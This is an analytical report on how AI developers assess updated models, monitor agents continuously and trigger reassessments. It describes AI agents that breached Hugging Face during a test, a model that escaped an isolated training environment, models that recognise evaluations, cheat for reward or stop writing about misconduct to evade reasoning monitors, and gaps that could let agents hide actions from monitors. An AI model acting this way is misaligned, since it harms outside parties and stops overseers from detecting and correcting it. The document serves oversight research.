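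Every stage depends on being able to return to an earlier version. OpenAI could do so in 2025 because it still had the previous GPT-4o ready to run. Old versions take up computing power, and the company now generally retires models that are two generations old, as TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports. The immediate predecessor remains available, which is enough if a fault is found within weeks, but if the fault built up over several updates, the last good version may be gone.

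### When does an update count as a new model?

An update often doesn't get the full assessment that a new model usually gets. In early 2025, OpenAI tested for severe risks such as cyberattacks only when a model might be at the frontier, and it published system cards only for big launches. It considered the April update fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

Counting a model as new only when its weights change would have caught that update but none of the Grok incidents or the faults at Anthropic. A definition based on capability would have missed all of them, since none made the model more able to do something dangerous. A better rule is to repeat any earlier test whose result the change could have made wrong. An instruction to write shorter answers probably doesn't affect what a model knows about viruses, but it can affect the quality of its code. A model that gets new tools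 or permission to work for longer needs new dangerous-capability tests, even if its weights are unchanged. Moving a model to different servers should change nothing, which is easy to check by running the same prompts on both.

OpenAI came close to this when it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026. It treated the updated models as distinct from the July versions, repeated the biology and cybersecurity tests, and concluded that the same risk levels and safeguards should apply. But GPT-6 Luna changed 22 days after it reached ChatGPT, and at that pace a developer can repeat automated tests each time but not a laboratory trial. The EU's code of practice allows lighter treatment for a model sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe.

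Any such allowance should compare the update with the last fully assessed version. Otherwise, a series of updates, each acceptably close to the one before, can take the model far from the version that was assessed.

### The case for small, frequent updates

If developers update less often, each update will probably bundle more changes, which makes faults harder to diagnose. With five changes, a fault could come from any one of them or from a bad interaction between any of the ten pairs. OpenAI tested its April changes separately but released them together, and a week after the launch it could still say only that each "may have" contributed. If it had released them one at a time, a fault that appeared after the fourth would have been traceable to that change or its combination with the previous three, and OpenAI could have removed that one change and kept the rest.

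Small updates also let a developer fix faults sooner. A company that updates twice a year has to either leave a known fault in place for months or make an exception to its schedule, and unscheduled updates tend to get less testing.

This only works if updates are far enough apart to observe separately. Anthropic's three faults in 2025 overlapped, as did two of its faults in 2026, and each produced different symptoms for different users, which looked like random variation. The company has since promised longer observation periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. If observing an update properly takes two weeks, a developer that ships one every week to the same users will have trouble telling which update caused a problem.

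Small changes can also add up. Suppose each update raises the rate of harmful responses by a tenth, starting from 0.1%. Detecting the first increase, to 0.11%, would take about 1.65 million responses per version, so almost any practical test would miss it. After eight updates, the rate would have more than doubled. A developer that still has the original version could detect the total increase with about 19,000 responses each from the original and latest versions.

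## Can continuous monitoring and reporting close the gap?

Many faults in chat models lasted until enough users had complained. A developer can shorten that delay by monitoring its models continuously, in training and internal use as well as after release, and by sending each warning straight to someone who can act on it. Directors would then hear of a serious problem within a day or two, before it appeared in the quarterly report.

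### From checkpoint to board

The hypothetical developer could build such a system mostly from parts that real companies already use. Its training software would start the quick screen of 20 intrusion tasks whenever it saved a checkpoint, then start the full set if the score was clearly higher than last time.

Monitors follow what the model does as it works, including the commands it runs, the tools it uses and its written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of this kind, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the layers fit together. First, activation probes, which need little compute, check the numbers inside the model for worrying patterns. If the probes flag something, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, and if the reviewer also flags it, an investigating agent reconstructs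 what happened. For sensitive work, another layer compares the transcript with outside evidence such as network logs. In its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and in internal use of Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the reviewer.

If the investigator finds signs of a serious breach, the system alerts staff on call, who decide whether the breach is real and whether to stop the job. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a default of pausing the work if staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because staff don't have to prove that the danger is real before acting.

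The executives get a live summary of the indicators and thresholds. It should show the date of each measurement, because otherwise an alert count from the past hour and a biology result from last year look equally current.

The board needs much less. An exception report is a short notice sent to directors only when an event they specified in advance occurs, such as an indicator crossing its threshold, an executive overruling the safety team, or a critical alert staying open for more than a day. It should give the figure and its age, what the executives have done, and whether the directors need to make a decision. When the invented cyber indicator reached 57, the directors could have received an exception report on the day the risk team finished its review, instead of waiting up to 91 days for the next quarterly meeting. OpenAI's alerts go to its security and training teams, so a developer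 that copied the system would still need a rule for sending confirmed alerts to the board. If the risk team sends the notice itself, managers have less opportunity to soften it.

### Which figures can a developer refresh every hour?

The refresh times below are estimates for the invented developer, except for the laboratory trial, which follows the one that Hong and colleagues ran.

| Indicator | Fastest realistic refresh | What limits it |
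|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions that monitors flag | Within an hour | Computing power |
| Share of model activity that monitors cover | Within an hour | Keeping a complete list of running jobs |
| Time from alert to human review | Within an hour | Very little |
| Quick screen of a checkpoint | 8 hours | Length of the tasks |
| Full intrusion test, one round | 40 hours | Length of the tasks |
| Full intrusion test, with improved tools and instructions | About two weeks | People reading the attempts |
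| Success rate of specialists' jailbreaks | Weeks | Specialists' time |
| Effect on novices in a laboratory | Most of a year | Laboratory work and analysis |

The hourly figures mostly record what models are doing and whether the controls are running, while the figures that take longer to produce mostly estimate what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. Continuous reporting therefore helps most with misbehaving agents and failing safeguards, and least with biological weapons.

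Researchers are finding faster ways to measure some indicators. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat, and that the company's probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire is assessing its own method, but such a probe could give a reading at every training step, while a behavioural test might take hours.

An indicator that updates quickly can still be hard to interpret. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses the result to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run, according to its *How we measure alignment*. If the share of flagged sessions rises from 0.10% to 0.15% in a week, the model may be behaving worse, the tasks may have changed, or engineers may have made the monitor more sensitive. The developer can test the last explanation by running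 this week's monitor on last week's sessions. If it flags 0.15% of those too, the change in the monitor probably explains the rise.

Rare events also take time to measure, however often a dashboard updates. A developer needs about three million sessions without a serious incident to be 95% confident that its model causes one less than once in a million sessions. At 100,000 sessions a day, that takes 30 days, and the conclusion holds only if the monitors would have caught an incident.

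### How quickly did OpenAI detect its own incidents?

On July 11–13, 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally.

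Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those tests, so slow monitoring had little to do with the delay. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any system that decides what to monitor based on how capable a model seems is vulnerable to the same mistake.

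OpenAI later expanded the monitoring and replayed the recorded attack through it. OpenAI also had a live incident in September, when a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| July attack, as it happened | Live, without misalignment monitors | 9 days from the start of the attack |
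| July attack, with the expanded monitors | Replay | About 30 minutes from the agents' escape |
| September escape | Live | Alert within 15 minutes, human review 3 minutes later |

The replayed alert came more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene well before the models reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

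This is plausible, but a replay is weaker evidence than a live detection. OpenAI expanded the monitors partly in response to the attack, so its engineers knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Monitors that detect the July attack may miss a different one. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the monitors, whereas live agents might have noticed them and hidden their plans. According to Diario TI, nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay.

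The replay also cannot show whether anyone would have answered the alert. Because of false alarms, OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for its most advanced training runs, Diario TI reports. Alerts from most other work reach staff only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic. The July agents were taking a test. If they breached Hugging Face on Sunday, July 12, an alert 30 hours earlier would have come between Friday evening and Saturday evening, and under the current rules the system might not have paged anyone until Monday.

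Automatic pauses would remove this wait. Some critical alerts can already pause the affected work, according to NDTV Profit, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that pauses the work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

The September case is better evidence because both the monitors and the staff had to respond to something new. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) dates it to September 20, a Sunday, so the three-minute response is impressive. Business Today notes that the team could investigate while the model was still training. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen containment.

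One success still doesn't show how many escapes the monitors miss. The alert also came after the model had reached the internet, and in 18 minutes an agent could send out 135 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the stop control that OpenAI announced in November can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds, but only after a person or an automated system triggers it.

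### Activity that the monitors do not cover

OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring since July. According to The Tribune, the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations for GPT-6 Astra and any model that matches or exceeds it. It also monitors everything its staff do with Codex. Developers also need to check that their monitors detect what they are supposed to, preferably with help from people who did not build them.

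Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, ran a pilot review at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, according to a Reuters story published by CNA. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to its internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The monitors may also have missed about 10% of the Codex traffic they should have covered between May and July.

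If monitors cover 90% of traffic and catch 90% of the incidents in it, they catch 81% of all incidents. That share would be lower if agents learned which traffic was unmonitored.

The researchers tested the system as it stood on July 21, before most of the expansion, so their findings are weak evidence about the current version. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes. METR corrected its notice on October 29 because one fix was still under way, according to Diario TI.

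The review was more useful to OpenAI than to outsiders. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The summary came out 72 days after the exercise ended, on October 22. The researchers could not disclose the redactions independently, though they expect later reviews to be more open.

OpenAI monitors public use of its models less closely than internal use, partly to protect customers' privacy. It has adapted the system for some external use of its most capable models, but does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own staff. Instead, the software can pause a conversation for the user to review, or alert a business customer's security team. OpenAI may therefore learn about a problem more slowly when it occurs among customers than when it occurs among its researchers.

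Anthropic also monitors its internal agents, but the public evidence, such as METR's exercise inside the company, mostly covers how well the monitors resist attack rather than how long an alert takes to reach a person. For its earlier study of four developers, METR received Anthropic's most capable internal model at the time, along with the model's raw reasoning and non-public information about how the company monitored its use of AI.

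Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published monitoring designs that, like OpenAI's, start with probes that need little compute and pass suspicious cases to a language model. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, compares them in its highlights for January 2026. Anthropic's probes are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they held up well when testers attacked them. DeepMind focused on cyberattacks, and existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried. Both designs are meant to catch people misusing a model, and neither addresses a model that learns to evade the probes.

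### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the invented developer's monitors check a million sessions a day, of which ten contain a real incident. The monitors catch 90% of real incidents and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless sessions. They produce nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of the alerts are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the developer needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

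Volumes like this are realistic. An earlier OpenAI monitor reviews tens of millions of agent interactions, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

The problem arises because real incidents are rare. For half the alerts to be real, the monitors could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 111,000. A single monitor is unlikely to be that accurate, which is one reason to use several in sequence. Suppose a second monitor rechecks every alert and keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, and a third keeps 90% of the remaining real alerts and 10% of the remaining false ones.

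| Stage | Real incidents still flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second monitor | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Third monitor | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

One person could now handle all the alerts, but the system misses 2.7 incidents a day, compared with one for the first monitor alone. The example also assumes that the monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the first monitor flags a harmless session because it is an authorised hacking exercise, the second will probably flag it too, and more false alarms will remain.

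OpenAI looks for incidents that its probes miss by sending a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the AI reviewer. In the invented example, the first monitor misses one incident a day, so a 5% sample would contain a missed incident about every 20 days. A quarterly estimate of the miss rate would rest on four or five cases, even if the reviewer recognised all of them. The developer therefore needs months to estimate how many incidents it misses, although it can count alerts hourly.

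### What monitoring costs

Running monitors in sequence also saves computing power. If fully investigating a session takes as much computing power as the session itself, investigating every session would double the total. Investigating 1% of them would add 1%, plus the small amount the first screen uses.

According to OpenAI's August post, its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference is the computing a model does to produce output, rather than to adjust its weights. Constantin reports the figure as roughly 20% compute overhead and calls it "a fifth of the machine", but the percentage applies only to monitored inference. If that makes up a quarter of a company's computing, the monitoring adds about 5% to the total. OpenAI also warns that the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work.

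A developer could save money by using a smaller model as the monitor, but it would probably catch less. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on Terra and Luna, two other models in the same family. Part of the difference came from OpenAI having tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. OpenAI's post gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how much the extra computing improves safety.

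### What happens when a developer tests every week?

Frequent testing produces false alarms even when each test is sound. Suppose the developer tests each week whether a model's rate of harmful responses has risen, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 13-week quarter is:

1 − 0.95^13 = 49%

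The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 13 tests, giving each about a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and keeping the chance for the whole quarter just under 5%. But this wastes information, because a slight rise in each of six consecutive weeks may never trigger an alarm, even though the six weeks together are strong evidence of a real increase.

A sequential test instead updates the evidence after each response. Suppose a model normally gives a harmful response 0.1% of the time, and the developer wants to know if the rate has doubled. The evidence score starts at 1. Every harmful response multiplies the score by 2, because harmful responses are twice as likely if the rate has doubled. Every harmless response multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, which lowers it slightly. The developer raises the alarm when the score reaches 20.

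If the rate is still 0.1%, the chance that the score will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks it. After 10,000 responses with the expected ten harmful ones, the score is about 0.05. With 20 harmful ones, it is about 48, well past the limit. If the rate has doubled, the test takes a little over 8,000 responses on average to raise the alarm.

A developer with 20 indicators can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by raising the limit for each from 20 to 400, but detection then takes about twice as long. The developer also has to restart the test after each update, which adds another chance of a false alarm. With four updates in a quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 19%.

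The calculation depends on the normal rate being 0.1%. If users start asking more dangerous questions, the rate can rise without any change in the model. The developer then needs a comparison group that still uses the old version.

If an alarm only starts a 40-hour automated test, earlier warning is worth a 49% chance of running that test unnecessarily each quarter. The developer should use a sequential test or confirm the result first when an alarm would stop a training run or go to the board.

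### When the model knows that someone is watching

Better statistics can't correct for a test that changes the behaviour it measures. When a model recognises that it is being tested, its developer can overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave in real use, as OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI cites. The study tested whether six models respect warnings, then examined how the same models behaved in similar situations in real Codex sessions. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

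All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the usual worry is that models will behave better when they recognise a test. This may be because many of them misunderstood the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. In the second case, they may have mistaken the genuine warning for an attack.

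Gaps of this size are a serious problem for thresholds, because even the smallest gap in the study exceeds the hypothetical developer's ten-point safety margin. The developer's indicator measures hacking skill, and the more worrying error there would be in the other direction, if a model scored below its real ability because it expected a high score to have consequences.

The tests are still useful for comparing models, since models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. This finding is tentative, because Hsu and Arnesen had only six models and could match test cases to real ones only approximately. A developer should be more confident about which of two versions respects warnings more often than about the exact percentage for either.

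Comparisons by outsiders have the same weakness. Gray Swan, a startup that tracks 17 risk indicators across developers, found reward hacking rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in behaviour, but if two models were only a few points apart, one might just be better at recognising the test.

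Monitoring real work avoids most of the artificial clues, but models can also learn to hide misconduct from monitors. OpenAI has observed that when a model earns less reward for revealing misconduct in its reasoning, it may continue the misconduct but stop writing about it. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample sets off a misalignment monitor, and keeps the sample in training. This keeps the monitor useful as an indicator, though the model may go on earning rewards for the bad behaviour until engineers fix the task.

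OpenAI's alerts became much faster in 2026, but they rely partly on monitors that read a model's reasoning, and those monitors may be losing accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

The UK AI Security Institute has warned British legislators that the ability to oversee AI systems is improving too slowly compared with the models themselves. This judgement is very general, and Infobae reports it second-hand from The Decoder. OpenAI raises the more specific concern that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A developer that wants a reliable trend therefore has to keep rebuilding its tests and run the old and new versions together for a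 while to measure how much of any change comes from the test.

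## Should elapsed time or compute growth force a new assessment?

Monitors can update some indicators every hour, but a full intrusion test or laboratory trial produces a new figure only when somebody decides to run it again. A reassessment trigger is a rule made in advance that requires a new risk assessment after a set time, a set growth in computing power or a set change in capability.

### The first triggers and what replaced them

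The first versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, along with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, used effective compute in their triggers for a new assessment. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles its computation and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective, its effective compute grows sixfold.

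| Developer | Early trigger | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twofold growth in effective compute (December 2023) | An assessment of each frontier model it plans to release, and of other systems or updates with large gains (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold growth, or three months of fine-tuning progress (May 2024) | Regular evaluations, and extra ones for models that may show an exceptional gain (February 2025) |
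| Anthropic | Fourfold growth, or six months of post-training progress (October 2024) | A report every three to six months, and extra analyses for significantly riskier or more capable models (February 2026) |

None of the replacements sets a figure for compute, although nine of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025 cover how often to run evaluations.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first ran a quick preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model it had comprehensively assessed. A pre-trained model met the fourfold trigger if it did as well on relevant tasks as the older model would have done with four times the training computation. Anthropic had no comparable measure for post-training, so it used six months of elapsed time instead. Once either limit was reached, Anthropic aimed to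 complete testing and make the resulting decision in about a month.

The calendar limit was originally three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic said the extra days had improved the results, and it extended the interval to six months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

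This complaint is reasonable, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous skill. But if a capability doubles every 122 days, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. The longer interval is an improvement only if the better tests make up for the extra growth between assessments.

### When would each trigger fire?

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of k in:

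365 × ln(k) / ln(g) days

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The last two columns show how much a model's time horizon would grow before each trigger fired.

| Trigger | Days until it fires | Growth if the horizon doubles every 122 days | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 93 | 1.7× | 2.1× |
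| Fourfold | 187 | 2.9× | 4.3× |
| Sixfold | 242 | 4.0× | 6.6× |

If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and reaches the fourfold trigger after 149 days, more than five weeks earlier. Developers can only roughly estimate this rate of improvement.

If effective compute had grown steadily, elapsed time would usually have triggered a new assessment before compute growth did. Anthropic's six-month interval would have ended four days before effective compute had grown fourfold. Google DeepMind's three-month interval would have ended five months before effective compute had grown sixfold. To grow sixfold within three months, effective compute would have had to grow about 1,300-fold a year.

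Growth is rarely steady, though. A developer may go months without a large training run and then start one far bigger than the last. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and ends with ten times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model. If compute accumulates at a constant rate, the run reaches twofold on day 20, fourfold on day 40 and sixfold on day 60. A calendar trigger might not fire during the run. With the fourfold trigger, testing would start on day 40. If it took a month and training continued, the results would arrive on day 70, when the model had reached sevenfold. During that month, the developer would have to choose between pausing the run and continuing to train a model that it had not assessed.

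### What compute leaves out

Before a run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use and can book evaluators. Computation is also easy to record and hard to fake. These are good reasons to schedule assessments by computation, but it has become a worse measure of danger.

Reinforcement learning is one reason. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning takes 5. If the developer multiplies the computation for reinforcement learning by ten, the total rises from 105 to 150, a factor of about 1.4. That increase is well below every trigger in the table, yet the model may have learned to finish long hacking tasks that it used to abandon.

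The training total also excludes the computation used to run the model. If a model breaks into a test network on 10% of attempts, an attacker who makes 16 independent attempts succeeds at least once 81% of the time. Cheaper computation can therefore make an old model more dangerous by allowing more attempts, and better tools can also make it more dangerous.

A newer model can also be better than an older one that took more compute to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from extra post-training on a smaller model. A rule based on raw compute, with GPT-4.5 as the baseline, would not have required a new assessment for GPT-5. OpenAI assessed it anyway because it was a major release. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so this case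 doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

Effective compute is meant to solve part of the problem by counting better algorithms as well as raw computation. If raw computation grows fivefold a year, a trigger set at a fourfold increase in raw computation takes 314 days to fire. By then, effective compute has grown about 10-fold if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about 19-fold if they improve sixfold.

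Anthropic's recent progress is the best evidence that a trigger based on raw compute can miss faster improvement in models. METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to a quotation in The Indian Express. A compute trigger would therefore have required new assessments only as often as before, while the models improved almost twice as fast.

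A trigger based on a good measure of effective compute would have adjusted automatically to faster progress. In its policy, Anthropic gives an example in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a ninefold total, and explains that doubling the rate of progress would make the total 81-fold. A trigger set at fourfold growth would then fire every 115 days instead of every 230, while a calendar trigger would stay at six months.

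Anthropic measured effective compute on pre-trained models and described the method as an open research question. The measure was therefore weakest for post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress.

### How old can Anthropic's Risk Reports get?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which covered models that were public on the day of publication. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, lets each report stop at a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted the reports to be thorough and stay useful for months, and thought this would be easier if staff did not have to add last-minute developments.

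The August report used the whole allowance by covering models as of July 15 and coming out 30 days later, on August 14. That was 171 days after the February report. If Anthropic takes the full six months before the next report, the information in the August report will be 214 days old by then. A capability that doubles every 122 days grows 3.4-fold in that time.

Two rules for extra analyses are meant to cover the gap. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed.

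The second rule is valuable because it applies to models that the public may never get. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that a model's risks are significantly greater, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. If staff took six weeks after training ended to decide, and the analysis came out 30 days later, Anthropic would meet its deadline even though 72 days had passed since training ended. This could realistically happen, since Anthropic finished training two internal models between August and October, after the August report's coverage date.

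The policy could fix this by starting the clock at an event that staff can't postpone by deliberating, such as the end of training or the first internal use. A developer would then have to publish some analyses of models that turned out to be no riskier than the last, but these could be short.

### What did Anthropic activate in November 2026?

On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had included the underlying decision in a share-sale filing nine days earlier. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that filing.

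| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| November 2 | This had already happened in the past, and the company might "imminently meet" its threshold for automated research |
| November 9 | It did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain |
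| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The November 9 entry comes from the model's system card, and the others come from the filing. The last two are compatible because the policy allows two ways of meeting the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress. For this second way, automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

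Anthropic was right to let expectations count. Benchmarks measure models that already exist, so a company that waits for a clear trend will find out late that its research has sped up. By its own account, this had happened to Anthropic before.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when, and its redactions kept METR from sharing the forecasts METR had seen. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to warn investors amply and a commercial reason not to frighten them, so outsiders can't tell from its motives whether the decision came early or late.

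The measurements alone could not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of a 2-times acceleration, because the plausible range was 1.5 to 2.8. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private version of the August report, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded in November that it had.

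The word "activated" suggests more than the policy requires, because meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to attempt ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and become better than its outside bug hunters at finding jailbreaks. It had already launched the security projects by April, according to its policy page. After the determination, it was still evaluating the implications.

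It is less clear whether the policy requires external review. The requirement covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it because of models that do not exist yet, it is uncertain whether any current model counts. Anthropic should settle this before its next report, since otherwise the requirement would depend on how the company interprets one phrase.

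### How large should the safety margin be?

Because tests and decisions take time, a developer has to act before a capability reaches its limit. The earlier formula for how stale a board's figures become also gives the size of the margin, with R as the days between figures, L as the days to process each one and D as the doubling time. In the worst case, a measurement falls just below the threshold, so nobody acts, and the capability grows by a factor of 2^((R + L) / D) before the next result reaches the decision-maker. To keep it below the limit, the developer has to set the threshold so that:

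limit / threshold ≥ 2^((R + L) / D)

If safeguards take another A days to install, the exponent includes A as well as R and L. The table assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable at a time horizon of 64 hours.

| Schedule | Total delay | Threshold if D = 122 days | Threshold if D = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days, 30 days' processing | 60 days | 46 hours | 40 hours |
| Every 91 days, 30 days' processing | 121 days | 32 hours | 25 hours |
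| Every 183 days, 30 days' processing | 213 days | 19 hours | 12 hours |
| Every 183 days, 30 days' processing, 60 days to install safeguards | 273 days | 14 hours | 8 hours |

With the slowest schedule, the developer has to act when a model's horizon reaches 14 hours, or even 8, to keep it below 64 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours in March 2026, would already have exceeded both thresholds. Preparing safeguards in advance shortens the delay by 60 days, which raises the 14-hour threshold to 19 hours without extra testing.

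The hypothetical developer's ten-point margin on its intrusion test is too small. Under the earlier assumption about how scores rise with the time horizon, the score takes 71 days to rise from 50 to 60 when D is 122, and 52 days when D is 89. A developer that tests every quarter and takes 30 days to process the result needs a threshold of about 43 at the slower pace (D = 122).

Faster progress quickly increases the required margin. If D halves, the margin is squared, so 2.0 becomes 4.0 and 3.4 becomes about 11. The developer should also allow for measurement error, multiplying the margin by 1.25 if the true horizon could be 25% above the measured one.

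Anthropic's first policy had a margin of this kind. The company tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute and intended its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute grows 1.25-fold in a month of testing, so the company needed a margin of 4 × 1.25, or 5, and six was enough. If the pace of progress had doubled, it would have needed a margin of 6.2, slightly more than it had.

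Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 and asked for informal forecasts instead. It admitted that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that figure, and that the science was too immature to predict precisely how far a model was from a threshold. That uncertainty is a reason to widen the margin rather than drop the number, because without a number staff can't easily tell when a delay has used up the time they had.

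A developer can also keep its threshold and test more often as a model gets closer to the limit. If the latest measurement is m and the limit is H, the next one is due within:

D × log₂(H / m) − L days

If the limit is 64 hours, the doubling time is 122 days and processing takes 30 days, a model measured at 32 hours needs another test within 92 days, and one measured at 45 hours needs another within 32 days. Above 54 hours, another test would produce its result too late, so the developer has to act on the measurement it already has. Anthropic had a similar rule in 2025: when a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

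All these margins depend on steady growth. No practical margin would be wide enough for a sudden jump, so developers still need to test models during training and before internal use.

### Which trigger is hardest to avoid?

| Trigger | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A jump soon after an assessment | Run a shallow test to meet the date, or stop coverage just before a new model |
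| Compute | Gains from tools, cheaper use and much of post-training | Compare each model only with the one before, or assume slow algorithmic progress |
| Capability | Skills that nobody tests, and gains beyond a test's range | Test with little effort, change the definition, or put off the finding |

Outsiders can enforce a calendar trigger without access to the company, because anyone can count the days since the last report. But they can't see whether the work behind the report was good. Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024 was a visible breach that did little harm and may have done some good. Weak elicitation completed on schedule would have been harder to notice and probably worse.

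Whether a compute trigger works depends largely on the baseline. If each model has three times the effective compute of the one before, a fourfold trigger that compares neighbouring models never fires, even though the second new model already has nine times the effective compute of the original. Anthropic avoided this by comparing each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment.

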